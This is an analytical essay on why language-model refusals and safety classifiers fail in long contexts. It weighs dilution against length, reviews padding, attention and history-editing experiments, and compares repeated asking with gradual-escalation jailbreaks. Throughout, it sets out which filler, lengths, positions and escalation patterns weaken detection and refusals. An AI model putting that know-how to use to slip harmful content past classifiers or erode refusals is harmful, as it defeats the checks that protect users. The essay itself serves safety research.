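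Dilution of the persona can't fully explain the results in *Persistent Personas?* either. The characters faded faster in the everyday dialogues than in the interviews, so refusals of unsafe questions should have recovered more in the everyday dialogues. But in long dialogues, models refused more unsafe questions after the interviews. They also refused more safe questions after the interviews, which suggests that part of the rise was a general readiness to refuse. After everyday requests, they refused more unsafe questions and fewer safe ones than at the start, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

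This difference between the two kinds of dialogue remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared them at equal token counts. Two harmless histories of the same length can therefore move refusals by different amounts, and "irrelevant" text isn't neutral just because it avoids the topic of the request. A hundred rounds of recipes and travel plans also contain a hundred cases of the model doing as it was asked, which could count as mild pressure. (Experiments that compare escalating conversations with low-harm ones of the same length address this more directly.)

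The result is limited because the rise in refusals comes from models whose refusals a persona had already weakened. The schoolboy is talking to a plain assistant, which has no persona to wear off. A hundred harmless rounds evidently don't always weaken refusals, but an ordinary assistant's refusals might still decline slowly over the same history.

### Reading an effect or a null result

If padding lowers the refusal rate for harmful tasks and raises the harm score, while the model handles benign tasks as before, then extra text is enough to make refusals fail, even without a persistent user. None of the results above shows this strongly. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits the pattern only slightly, and Grok 4 Fast changed a lot but also lost its competence.

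Even a clean effect would not establish dilution, because neutral padding changes two quantities at once. If the request has *r* tokens and the padding has *p*, the total length is *r* + *p* and the request's share of it is

*r* / (*r* + *p*)

Adding 9,900 tokens of a novel to a 100-token request raises the context length from 100 to 10,000 tokens and cuts the request's share of the context from 100% to 1%. Either change could explain any effect on refusals. The model may handle 10,000 tokens of any text poorly, or it may handle the length well but give too little weight to a request that makes up so little of the context.

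The benign tasks don't show whether dilution or general degradation is the cause, because dilution would affect them too. A request for a thank-you letter loses as much attention in a novel's worth of padding as a request for a forged note. If both kinds of task fail, that is evidence against a problem specific to safety, but the common cause might still be dilution. If only refusals fail, general degradation is still possible, because refusing could be more fragile than writing letters. Separating dilution from general degradation requires changing the harmful passage's share of the context without changing the total length, for example by repeating the passage and removing an equal amount of padding.

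A null result is easier to overinterpret. It makes the content of the original conversation the more likely cause of the failure, but it applies only to the type, length and position of padding tested. The refusal rate can also stay flat because two effects cancel out, such as confusion adding refusals while dilution removes them. A low starting refusal rate can hide an effect too. GPT-4.1-nano refused only 5% of the harmful tasks without padding, so its rate could hardly have fallen further, however much the padding weakened its safety training. With 44 tasks, a real change of ten percentage points amounts to four or five tasks, which is easy to mistake for noise.

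## Separating total length from dilution

Neutral padding makes a text longer and also lowers the share of it that is unsafe. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled texts to the same length in two ways. For benign fill, they put a short unsafe passage inside neutral text from Wikipedia. For repetition, they copied the passage until it filled the whole text. The unsafe share of a long text is then close to zero with benign fill and 100% with repetition. They tested safety classifiers, so the experiment did not measure refusals.

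The passages were harmful prompts and harmful model replies from 17 public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, each double the last, with 1,100 unsafe passages per length. When the filler was benign, they placed the passage at one of five positions between the start and the end. They screened the Wikipedia text with several classifiers beforehand and dropped every chunk that any classifier flagged. They also hid safe passages in the same filler to count false alarms.

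### Detection rates by length

With benign fill, the 13 classifiers detected an average of 76.0% of the unsafe passages at 256 words and 25.1% at 32,768 words. With repetition, the average fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. These averages use the strict setting for the two classifiers that also have a loose one. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the drop in detection and that length causes a smaller part.

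The table shows seven of the classifiers with benign fill. The last column gives the share of safe texts that each classifier labelled safe at the longest length.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Safe texts, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 95% |
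| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 85% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 98% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

NemotronGuardV2 improved after 4,096 words, and two other classifiers improved slightly at the longest length, so the decline is not monotonic for every classifier, although Chen and colleagues describe it that way. The size of the loss also varied widely, with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard losing 15 points and WildGuard losing nearly everything.

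Part of WildGuard's loss is a formatting problem. At 32,768 words, 40% of its outputs had no readable label, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors. Three other classifiers had the same problem, at rates between 6.5% and 36%. These errors look more like a general loss of competence than a failure to notice harm.

Accuracy on safe texts changed little, rising by an average of 1.3 points across all the classifiers and settings. (Chen and colleagues report a fall, but their figures for the individual classifiers average out to a rise.) They infer that long contexts mainly weaken the detection of unsafe content. But ShieldGemma labelled every text safe from 16,384 words on, which gave it a perfect score on the safe ones. A classifier that can no longer tell safe texts from unsafe ones will still do well on the safe ones if "safe" is its default answer. The safe passages are therefore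 a weaker control than the benign tasks in the padded AgentHarm experiments, where a model had to do some work to score.

### Side effects of repetition

Detection dropped by 51 points with benign fill and by 18 with repetition. The 33-point difference, about two thirds of the loss with benign fill, doesn't isolate the effect of dilution because the two conditions differ in more than their share of unsafe content.

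Repeating the passage gives the classifier more chances to detect it. A 100-word passage fits into a 256-word text two or three times and into the longest text about 330 times, so detection should, if anything, rise with length. It fell, which suggests that length lowers detection by more than 18 points and dilution by less than 33. These figures may need only a small correction, though, because a classifier that misses one copy could well miss them all.

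Classifiers were also probably trained on few documents that repeat one paragraph 330 times, and such strange text might make them less or more likely to flag it. Repeating safe passages to the same lengths would show whether classifiers flag such texts regardless of content, but Chen and colleagues repeated only unsafe ones.

Other methods of isolating length have side effects too. Masking the filler leaves gaps in position, as Liu objected. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* also placed up to 30,000 blank tokens before a problem and its question, to keep the distance between them the same. Accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for a Llama model and 17% for a Mistral model. Blank tokens carry almost no meaning but take some attention, so this design doesn't hold the problem's share of attention constant either.

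### How much attention the passage keeps

If dilution is the cause, the unsafe passage should receive less attention as filler accumulates. Chen and colleagues measured this in six classifiers, at the last token of the input, where the classifier produces its label. They calculated the shares of attention that went to the unsafe passage, the filler and the fixed template (the system prompt and formatting), then averaged them over all layers and heads, the units within each layer that distribute attention separately.

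With benign fill, the passage received 3.0 to 5.1 times less attention at 32,768 words than at 256. With repetition it received more.

A simple calculation gives a baseline for that fall. Attention uses a formula called softmax, which gives a token with score *s* a weight of e^*s* and divides it by the sum of all the weights. Suppose that every word of filler has the same score and every word of the passage has a higher one, so that one passage word weighs as much as *w* filler words. If the passage has *r* words and the text has *L*, the passage's share of attention is

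*rw* / (*rw* + *L* − *r*)

*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a denominator of the same form to show why a fixed score advantage can't protect relevant text from dilution indefinitely. As filler is added, its total weight grows while the relevant passage's weight stays the same.

If all words have equal weight (*w* = 1), a 100-word passage's share of the total weight falls from 39% in a 256-word text to 0.3% in a 32,768-word text, a 128-fold drop that matches the increase in length. If each passage word weighs as much as 100 filler words, the share falls from 98% to 23%, a 4.2-fold drop. The measured drop of 3.0- to 5.1-fold is much closer to the second case. This is consistent with the classifiers still giving the passage much more weight than the filler in very long texts, but does not establish it.

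That conclusion doesn't follow from the averages alone, because the formula leaves out the template. Suppose the template has a fixed weight of 10,000 and passage words weigh no more than filler words. The passage's share is then 100 / 10,256, or 0.98%, in the short text and 100 / 42,768, or 0.23%, in the long one. This is also a 4.2-fold drop, so the drop can occur without passage words weighing more than filler words.

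A template could plausibly take that large a share of attention. Models often give a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a context, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a mathematical artefact that doesn't make those tokens important. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context.

In a single head, the heavy template would also lose three quarters of its attention as the text grew, whereas Chen and colleagues found only a slight decrease in most models. But their figure is an average, and heads that attend almost only to the template would keep it high whatever the other heads did. A better test compares attention per token in the passage with attention per token in the filler, head by head. Chen and colleagues did this and found a small set of heads that strongly favoured the passage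 at every length. So the inference is right about some heads, though the 3- to 5-fold drop doesn't establish it.

The rise under repetition is less informative than it looks. Without filler, the template is the only other text that receives attention, so the copies' combined share of attention has to rise with length unless the scores change. Each copy still receives less attention than before.

### Does restoring attention restore detection?

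A drop in attention that accompanies a drop in detection may not have caused it. Chen and colleagues found that attention and detection were correlated across their six classifiers and eight lengths, even after controlling for length (a partial correlation of 0.56). As a possible intermediate step, they measured how far each classifier's score for "unsafe" exceeded its score for "safe". That margin shrank with benign fill but didn't shrink systematically with repetition. They describe these results as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one, since some other property of the models could drive the correlations.

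Liu has similar evidence from 126,473 trials of the code-lookup task. Attention to the sentence with the right code explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' loss, whereas the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In texts without a conflicting code, attention explained only 2% to 10%. The relation also had a threshold. One model did almost as well as in a short text until the sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then got worse quickly. If classifiers have thresholds too, a threefold drop might make one classifier fail without affecting another.

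Unlike Liu, Chen and colleagues changed the attention. In texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, they raised the attention from the last token to the passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. Detection rose by 1.5 percentage points when they doubled this attention and by 6.4 points when they multiplied it by eight. The same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that attention in the selected heads contributes to detection, but the gain is small compared with what the classifiers had lost. One possible reason is that the intervention changes only what the last token takes from the passage, not how the model processed the text before that.

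Hiding all the filler had a larger effect, raising detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. When Chen and colleagues instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of random filler visible, the rate fell to 24.0%. This comparison can't support their conclusion that detection depends on preserving the evidence and not on shortening the input, because hiding the passage left nothing harmful to detect. The 24.0% presumably consists of false alarms. Hiding the filler removes the dilution and shortens the input at the same time, so either change could explain the recovery.

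The most useful test for a deployed classifier doesn't require knowing where the harm is. Chen and colleagues sharpened attention in selected heads by dividing every attention score by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. In the worked example, dividing by 0.5 would turn an advantage of 100 to 1 into 10,000 to 1 and increase the passage's share of the long text from 23% to 97%. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Without sharpening, the average F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. The best setting recovered part of that loss, raising F1 at 32,768 words to 56.2.

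Splitting the text into chunks and flagging the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe did better, with an F1 of 78.1 at the longest length, but it also raised more false alarms. With 256-word chunks, the classifiers flagged 14% of safe texts at 256 words and 45% at 32,768. As a diagnostic test, chunking has the same weakness as hiding the filler, because each chunk is both short and undiluted.

The recovery was larger in a retrieval task. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a small model pick the document that answered a question from as many as 10,000 documents, about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Some attention heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, so part of the information was present but had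 too little influence on the answer. Scaling up the attention scores as the collection grew, and limiting how many documents some layers could attend to, raised accuracy at the largest size from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional search model built on the same base model scored 20.2%. The result shows that dilution can cause near-total failure in retrieval and that much of the failure can be reversible, but the study didn't test refusals.

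Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) report in *Attention Slipping* that sharpening attention made chat models comply less often with disguised harmful requests. They note that this might be because sharpening makes the model overlook the request and answer harmlessly.

### From classifiers to chat models

A classifier that misses a harmful passage has failed at something close to recognition. A chat model could recognise the same passage and still comply, and the detection rates above don't measure that kind of refusal failure. A classifier also has to report harm anywhere in the text, whereas a chat model mostly has to respond to the latest message. The passages were self-contained, so the tests didn't require a model to infer harm from fragments.

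Some of the measurements extend to general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues ran the same texts through the models from which developers had built the six classifiers, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Largely the same heads favoured the unsafe passage in both, but at 32,768 words the classifiers' most selective heads gave it 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as those of the original models. If refusals depend on that attention, chat models may be more vulnerable to dilution than the classifiers are, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the original models refused anything. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that longer harmless reasoning lowered a reasoning model's attention to a harmful request relative to the harmless part of the prompt.

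A passage's position affects detection even when the prompt's length and the passage's share of it stay the same. In prompts of 16,384 words, classifiers caught passages at the start or end 31 points more often than passages in the middle, compared with 7 points at 256 words. A late request in a chat sits at the end, where detection is usually better, while an instruction or an early warning sign may be in the middle.

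The kind of filler matters too. When Chen and colleagues used real chatbot conversations instead of Wikipedia, average detection in the six classifiers fell from 69% to 27% over the same range of lengths. With computer code it fell from 84% to 49%. The passages were the same, so the 15-point gap at 256 words can't come from length or from the passage's share of the words. Perhaps chat logs compete harder for attention because they consist of requests and replies, as the passages do. Similarity doesn't always hurt, however. Wikipedia text on the passage's topic gave slightly better detection than random Wikipedia text, by 2 to 4 points. (The chat and code results rest on only about 50 unsafe passages per length.)

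### Adapting the design to a conversation

Filling a chat with copies of a request would be a poor test of refusal. Each copy in an earlier turn would need a reply, and the replies would set a precedent for refusing or complying. Even without replies, hundreds of copies would amount to extreme insistence.

A milder version uses only ten copies, all in the final message. Suppose the schoolboy's request for the forged note takes 30 tokens and follows neutral turns about crop rotation, which the experimenter trims to reach a fixed total length. The table gives the request's share of the context in four conditions.

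| Copies of the request | 3,000 tokens in total | 30,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ten | 10% | 1% |

One copy in 3,000 tokens takes up the same share of the context as ten copies in 30,000. If dilution alone matters, the model should comply about equally often in those two conditions, more often with one copy in 30,000 tokens, and least often with ten copies in 3,000. If length alone matters, it should comply more often at 30,000 tokens than at 3,000, regardless of the number of copies. If insistence alone matters, it should comply more often with ten copies than with one at both lengths. Adding copies reduces dilution but increases insistence, and the two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference between one copy and ten would be hard to interpret.

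The experimenter should run the same four conditions with the thank-you letter as a benign control. A second version would repeat the safety instruction ten times at the top of the context and include the request only once, because dilution may weaken the instruction while the request, being last, still gets plenty of attention. Repetition also emphasizes the instruction, so this version needs to be run in the short context too. If repetition restores refusals at 30,000 tokens but makes no difference at 3,000, dilution of the instruction is a plausible cause, unless the model was already refusing nearly everything at 3,000.

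## Shuffling, paraphrasing and cutting the earlier turns

To test whether the content of the earlier turns matters, and not just their length, an experimenter can take a conversation in which the model complied, edit the history and repeat the final request. If the model now refuses more often, the edit may have removed something that contributed to its compliance. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried several such edits in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*.

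They treated the history as a series of scenes. GPT-4o scored the model's answer to the final request from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (doing everything asked). It saw only the harmful instruction and the answer, so the edited history could not directly affect its scores.

| Edit | Procedure | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Put the scenes in random order, with three random seeds, and average the scores | Substantially lower |
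| Truncation | Keep only the first 30% or 50% of each scene | Lower |
| Last scenes only | Keep the last one or two scenes | Lower with two scenes than with one |
| Inserted refusal | Add a refusal at the start, middle or end | Lower in every position, with a stronger effect later on |
| Replaced opening | Swap the first scene for a firmly worded refusal | Among the largest reductions |

The results suggest, at most, that order matters as well as content. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the shuffling result that failures depend on the path of the conversation rather than on its content. But compliance also fell when they truncated the conversation or inserted refusals, and those edits change the content while leaving the remaining scenes in order.

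### Cuts and inserted refusals

Truncating the history makes the request a larger share of the context, but it also removes much of the earlier pressure. Refusals should therefore recover whether dilution or pressure caused the failures, so truncation can't distinguish between the two causes.

The comparison between one scene and two is more informative. Compliance was lower with two, although dilution and a simple build-up of pressure both predict that it would be higher, since two scenes contain more text and more precedents. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that once the early scenes are gone, the intermediate ones act as noise. In the schoolboy's chat, the excuse note from the short story might be a clearer precedent alone than after half a scene about sports day. The result counts against any account in which each extra turn simply adds to the effect, though the content of one scene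 could easily outweigh a small effect of length.

The effect of the inserted refusals is consistent with in-context pressure, since a model that follows its own earlier compliance should also follow its own earlier refusals. But the inserted text also warned of misuse or serious harm, which could have helped the model recognize the harm again. Inserting a refusal for an unrelated reason, such as telling the boy that the model has reached its limit of letters for the day, would separate these explanations. If that also made later refusals more likely, precedent alone would be enough to produce the effect.

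Late refusals may have had more effect because they were closer to the final request, or because no compliant scene came after them. Adding a few neutral turns after the refusal would increase the distance without adding another concession. Replacing the first scene with a refusal also removes the opening, which may matter by itself, since an internal signal linked to refusal fell most sharply after the first turn. Deleting the first scene without replacing it would test that.

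Refusals that occur naturally are harder to interpret. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that five-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, whereas attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did. The requests refused early may have been the ones the model was most likely to refuse anyway. Inserting a refusal into an existing history avoids that problem. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues had kept refusals out of their histories, so the inserted refusal was probably the only one in its conversation. One more refusal could make less difference in an ordinary chat, where the model may already have refused several times.

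### How many cases failed without a history

In a separate ablation (a test that removes one component of a method), Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the history by sending every message as a new conversation. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, this reduced Llama-3-8B's failure rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other component did.

They report a 94% failure rate on that benchmark with the full method, presumably for the same model. If the 25.5% decrease is in percentage points, 68.5% of cases still failed without any history. If it is relative, 70% did. If the 94% is for another model, using Llama-3-8B's 89% failure rate on a second benchmark, HarmBench, gives 64% or 66%. In each case, about two thirds of the cases failed with no earlier turns to weaken the refusal.

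Many of those cases may not strictly be refusal failures, because the user's turns contained reworded versions of the harmful requests.

The ablation probably also understates the history's effect. A case counted as a failure if any answer within a budget of seven turns got the top score, so the model had several chances to fail even without a history. If each of seven independent tries had a 15% chance of failure, 68% of cases would include at least one failure. At 33% per try, 94% would. The tries weren't really independent, but this rough calculation suggests that the history more than doubled the chance of failure per message while raising the rate per case by only about a third.

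A no-history condition with the same final request would also help to interpret the shuffled histories. Shuffling can't remove more pressure than deleting the history. If the model complied less with a shuffled history than with none, the shuffling must have added something, such as confusion or clearer evidence of harm.

### Order, coherence and the last scene

Shuffling keeps every word of the history but can make it incoherent. Suppose the boy's story introduces a girl who dreads sports day, then has her mother agree to help, and then quotes the excuse note. If the note comes first, it refers to a girl and an event that the story hasn't introduced yet.

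A model may respond to such a muddled history with vague or general advice. The judge's scale gives general or theoretical information a 2, so confusion could lower the average score without any more refusals. Counting refusals separately from vague answers would reveal this, as would asking for the harmless thank-you letter after the same shuffled history.

Shuffling can also move the scene just before the final request, which is often the most relevant one. A random order of *n* scenes leaves the last one in place with probability 1/*n*, so shuffling four scenes moves it three-quarters of the time. The drop in compliance could therefore come from moving that one scene, even if the order of the others made no difference. An experimenter can test this by keeping the last scene in place and permuting the other three. These have only six possible orders, including the original, so running them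 all is practical.

Some conversation histories are easier to reorder than others. The boy's homework, packing list and complaint about the pool could swap places without confusing anybody, but the parts of his story could not. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which users clarify a harmless purpose, permuted types of user message under four constraints that kept only natural sequences. A shuffling experiment could likewise use only orders that a reader, unaware of the results, judges to make sense. Building conversations in different orders from the start, as Li and colleagues did for *SoK*, avoids broken references but lets the model write different replies in each order.

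Reordering the earlier turns can change more than one possible cause of the failure, even if the conversation stays coherent. The order of the turns is sometimes evidence of harm, because a gradual approach to a forbidden topic can reveal what the user wants. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that analyses the whole conversation, and more attacks succeeded against it on both models tested when the experimenters shuffled the history. If a chat model uses the same evidence, shuffling could make harm harder to recognise while also disrupting the pressure to comply. The first effect would raise the compliance rate and the second would lower it, so the rate shows only their combined effect.

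### Histories selected because they succeeded

If the tested histories had already led to compliance, almost any edit would lower the score, even one that changed nothing important. This is a serious concern with the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, because nearly all of their cases ended in compliance, and the procedure allowed retries and kept refusals out of the history.

The size of this error depends on how much luck contributed to the original successes. Suppose each conversation has its own probability *p* that the model complies with the final request. Among conversations in which the model complied once, the expected compliance rate on a second try is

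mean(*p*²) / mean(*p*)

where both means cover all the conversations before selection. If *p* is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, the model complies 60% of the time overall. An experimenter who keeps only the successes starts from 100%, and on a second try the rate is 75%. That is a drop of 25 points with no edit at all.

*PsychJail* (2026), an attack study, reports a drop of comparable size. Its conversations with Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 79.7% of cases by the third turn, while a replay succeeded in 61.2%. The replay may have differed from the original in other ways, so chance may not explain all of the 18.5-point drop. But a shuffling experiment that found a drop of that size would need to rule out chance.

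The usual remedy is to rerun the final request with the unedited history and use the new compliance rate as the baseline. This fails if the experimenter has made the model deterministic, so that the same text always produces the same answer, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did in at least one of their robustness checks. A conversation may still have succeeded by luck, through some trivial choice of words that any edit would disturb. The baseline then has to come from small edits that shouldn't matter.

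*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) includes a control of this kind. The experimenters took harmless prompts that models wrongly refused and replaced one word, chosen for its link to refusal, with a neutral synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points. Since every prompt was selected because a model had refused it, a large selection effect should have appeared in both conditions. Its absence from the control makes the effect of the synonyms much more credible.

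Selecting only successful attacks also hides edits that would have made the model comply more. He and colleagues therefore tested failed attacks as well. They removed one earlier exchange at a time, kept the final request and generated a new answer. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the cuts turned an unsafe outcome into a safe one. In failed attacks, 5.9% of the cuts turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. They infer that only some of the turns drive an attack's success.

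Part of the 47.1% may be chance, because He and colleagues compare each new answer with the original outcome and not with a second answer to the full history. The two percentages allow a partial check. If a cut has no effect, the answers before and after it are two draws with the same odds, so changes towards safety should be about as common as changes away from it. The percentages would fit this if failed attacks had eight times as many cuts as successful ones. If both had the same number of cuts, changes towards safety would be eight times as common as changes away from it.

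The stopping rule biases this check because each conversation ended at its first unsafe answer. An unsafe answer at turn 3 entered the comparison, but a safe one dropped out when the conversation moved on to turn 4. Chance alone would then produce more changes towards safety than away from it. The cuts may well have mattered, but measuring how much would require a second answer to the full history.

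### Paraphrasing as a control

None of the edits in the history test changes the wording of the earlier turns while keeping their meaning and order. Paraphrasing every earlier turn at about the same length would do this, but no published study appears to have tried it with a whole history.

Studies of single prompts give mixed hints about the likely result. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) scrambled the words of attack prompts and had a model rebuild them. The success rate fell only from 80% to 77.5%, so exact wording apparently mattered little. The synonym experiment found that one word could matter a great deal, but it used harmless prompts that sounded harmful, where a model's decision probably depends more on individual words. A long history gives a paraphraser many more words to change, though each one is further from the request.

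Paraphrasing is most useful alongside shuffling, on the same set of histories and with the same baseline.

| | Shuffled history: compliance stays the same | Shuffled history: compliance falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrased history: compliance stays the same** | Neither exact wording nor order seems necessary; general meaning or the amount of text could be | Order, coherence or the position of the last scene matters, and the fall isn't just a result of editing the text |
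| **Paraphrased history: compliance falls** | Exact wording matters, or the paraphrase changed the meaning | The histories may be too fragile to survive any edit, so the shuffling result says little about order |

The top-right result would strengthen the case made by Li, Zhang and colleagues, since it would rule out that their successful histories failed under any disturbance. Fixing the last scene and using only coherent orders would then narrow the cause to order itself. The bottom-right result would leave their conclusion with little support.

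All three explanations predict that the effect will survive paraphrasing, so its survival wouldn't show which one is correct. If the effect disappears, an experimenter should first suspect that the paraphrases changed more than the wording. For example, if the original history described a forged note as "a bit of paperwork" and the paraphrase called it a forgery, the model might refuse because the harm had become easier to recognise.

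### Checking that the meaning survived

Paraphrases that look equivalent can be different requests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answers. The experimenters wrote five paraphrases of each type of objection, intending to change the words and keep the pressure constant. The models appeared to abandon their answer 0.9% of the time with one paraphrase and 25% to 30% of the time with three of the others.

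The three paraphrases had dropped an explicit request to reconsider or double-check. Without it, models often responded to the framing instead of the question. A model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. The grading had counted such replies as abandoned answers, and a second pass showed that they made up 50% to 99% of apparent abandonments, depending on the model. The experimenters kept the faulty paraphrases because they had fixed their materials before collecting data, and rewriting them after seeing the results could have biased the study.

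A paraphrase of a thirty-turn history can go wrong in many more places, so it has to be checked before the experiment. A general similarity score is probably too coarse, since losing one short request may barely change it. Researchers would do better to list what each turn does, such as asking, insisting, conceding or warning, and have readers who don't know the results confirm that the paraphrase does the same. These readers should also rate its politeness and insistence. When the boy says that his mother "would sign anyway", the paraphrase can be that she "would put her name to it regardless", but not that she "has agreed to it", because that turns a guess into permission.

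Testing several independent paraphrases of each history would show how much the result depends on the rewriting. If compliance is 70% with the original and ranges from 65% to 72% across five paraphrases, wording has little effect. If it ranges from 20% to 70%, an average would hide this important variation, and the experimenter should compare the paraphrases with the highest and lowest compliance to find what changed.

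### Rewriting one speaker at a time

User turns and assistant turns could contribute to a failure for different reasons, because the user's turns contain the insistence and most of the reframing, while the assistant's turns contain the precedents. The model also wrote the assistant's turns itself, so a paraphrase by another model may sound less like it. If familiar phrasing helps the model continue in the same way, a paraphrase could weaken the precedent even when it preserves the meaning.

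The risks of a faulty paraphrase also differ between user and assistant turns. In the user's turns, a rewriter might soften the insistence or make the harm more explicit. In the assistant's turns, it might delete a caution, add one, or change "Here's the note for your story" to "Here's the note", which removes the fictional setting. Adding or deleting cautions is a particular concern because, as *GRAF* (2025) argues, refusals and safety warnings in the history make later refusals more likely.

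An experimenter can separate the effects of the user's wording and the assistant's by testing four versions of each history: the original, one with only the user's turns paraphrased, one with only the assistant's turns paraphrased, and one with both. If compliance falls only when the assistant's turns change, the model's own phrasing is the likely cause, provided the paraphrases keep all the cautions and concessions. If it falls only when the user's turns change, some feature of the user's wording mattered. If compliance falls only when both change, the model may need at least one side of the conversation intact to continue the pattern. Paraphrases of the assistant's turns written by the tested model would keep its style, so comparing them with another model's paraphrases would show whether style matters.

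## Comparing gradual escalation with matched conversations

Experimenters can hold several new conversations instead of editing a recorded one. The conversations all end in the same request after the same number of turns, but the user's earlier requests differ. Li and colleagues ran two such experiments for *SoK* to decide between two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a longer history weakens refusals whatever it contains. The organisation hypothesis is that the sequence of requests matters even if the amount of context stays the same.

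### Repeated asking and gradual escalation

The first experiment tested 100 harmful requests on each of four models under three conditions. In the direct condition, the user sent only the request. In the persistence condition, the user repeated the request in slightly different words after each refusal, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the user followed a published method called foot-in-the-door, starting with safe questions on a related topic and moving towards the request over at most ten turns. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a request counted as granted if any response scored at least 4.

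| Model | Direct | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence succeeded on two to six more requests than asking directly, a difference that could be chance on any one model. Escalation succeeded on 35 to 59 more requests than persistence. Some of escalation's successes aren't refusal failures, because Llama-3 granted 34 of the requests when they were asked on their own. But under escalation it must also have granted at least 62 of the 66 it had refused.

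The persistence condition also controls for the number of chances to fail, since one high score counts as a failure in either condition. If GPT-4o had a 12% chance of granting each of ten independent tries, it would grant 72% of the requests at least once, about the same as under escalation. Under persistence, it granted only 18%. Either GPT-4o refuses the same requests however the user words them, or refusing once makes it more likely to refuse again. Sending each rewording in a new chat would distinguish the two, but the experiment has no such condition.

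### Refusals in the history

In the persistence condition, the user asks again only after a refusal, so the history contains only refusals until the model complies. An escalated history presumably consists mostly of answers, because the early questions are safe. The two conditions therefore differ in how the model has already responded, as well as in how the conversation is organised. The earlier responses may affect the result, since Li, Zhang and colleagues found that inserting refusals into a history reduced compliance.

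Newer models differ in how they react to their own refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about types of institution. In one condition, the model had just refused an extreme request on a different topic. Compared with asking directly, that refusal lowered compliance by 12 to 31 percentage points on five models but raised it by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and 11 on Opus 4.5. Jordan notes that no condition began with a harmless exchange on a different topic, so the change of subject may explain part of the effect. The opinion requests are also much milder than those in *SoK*.

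If refusals did protect the four models in the first experiment, the refusals accumulated over ten turns of repeated asking could have offset any harm from the conversation's length. That would explain why the compliance rate stayed almost flat. The small effect of persistence is therefore weak evidence that length is harmless.

It also doesn't contradict the steep decline that Salmani and Lewis attribute to sustained persistence. Their shadow user could build on earlier concessions. In *SoK*, the user repeats the request only while the model is refusing, so a full concession never influences a later reply.

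### Unequal length and uncertain scores

Conversations with the same number of turns can differ in length. Suppose each user message takes 40 tokens, a refusal 60 and a helpful answer 400. Nine turns of persistence, each refused, then total 900 tokens, while nine turns of escalation, each answered, total 3,960. Li and colleagues call the two conditions comparable in length, but they fixed the ten-turn limit rather than the token count.

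Length alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in those invented figures, where DeepSeek-V3's compliance rises from 45% to 82% with 3,000 extra tokens. In the padding experiments, which used different tasks, up to 50,000 extra tokens only slightly reduced the refusals of a later version, DeepSeek-V3.1.

Scoring errors are a more serious worry. Plain refusals are easy to score, so most mistakes probably fall in the escalation condition, where a model may give a cooperative answer that doesn't achieve the harmful aim. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same foot-in-the-door method on a different set of 159 harmful requests. With GPT-4o, the method succeeded on 86.8% of them according to its own judge, but on only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. With GPT-5, the rates were 71.1% and 12.0%.

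Unanimity is a strict standard, and Li and colleagues used a graded judge, the type that Zhang and colleagues found most stable. Li and colleagues' 71% for GPT-4o is therefore probably less inflated than the 86.8%, but the gap between escalation and persistence could still be much smaller than it looks.

The method Zhang and colleagues describe also adapts to refusals by reworking the exchange or adding an intermediate step, while the persistence user only rewords the request. Part of the advantage of escalation may come from this extra adaptation rather than from the gradual order.

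### Rising, low and random harm

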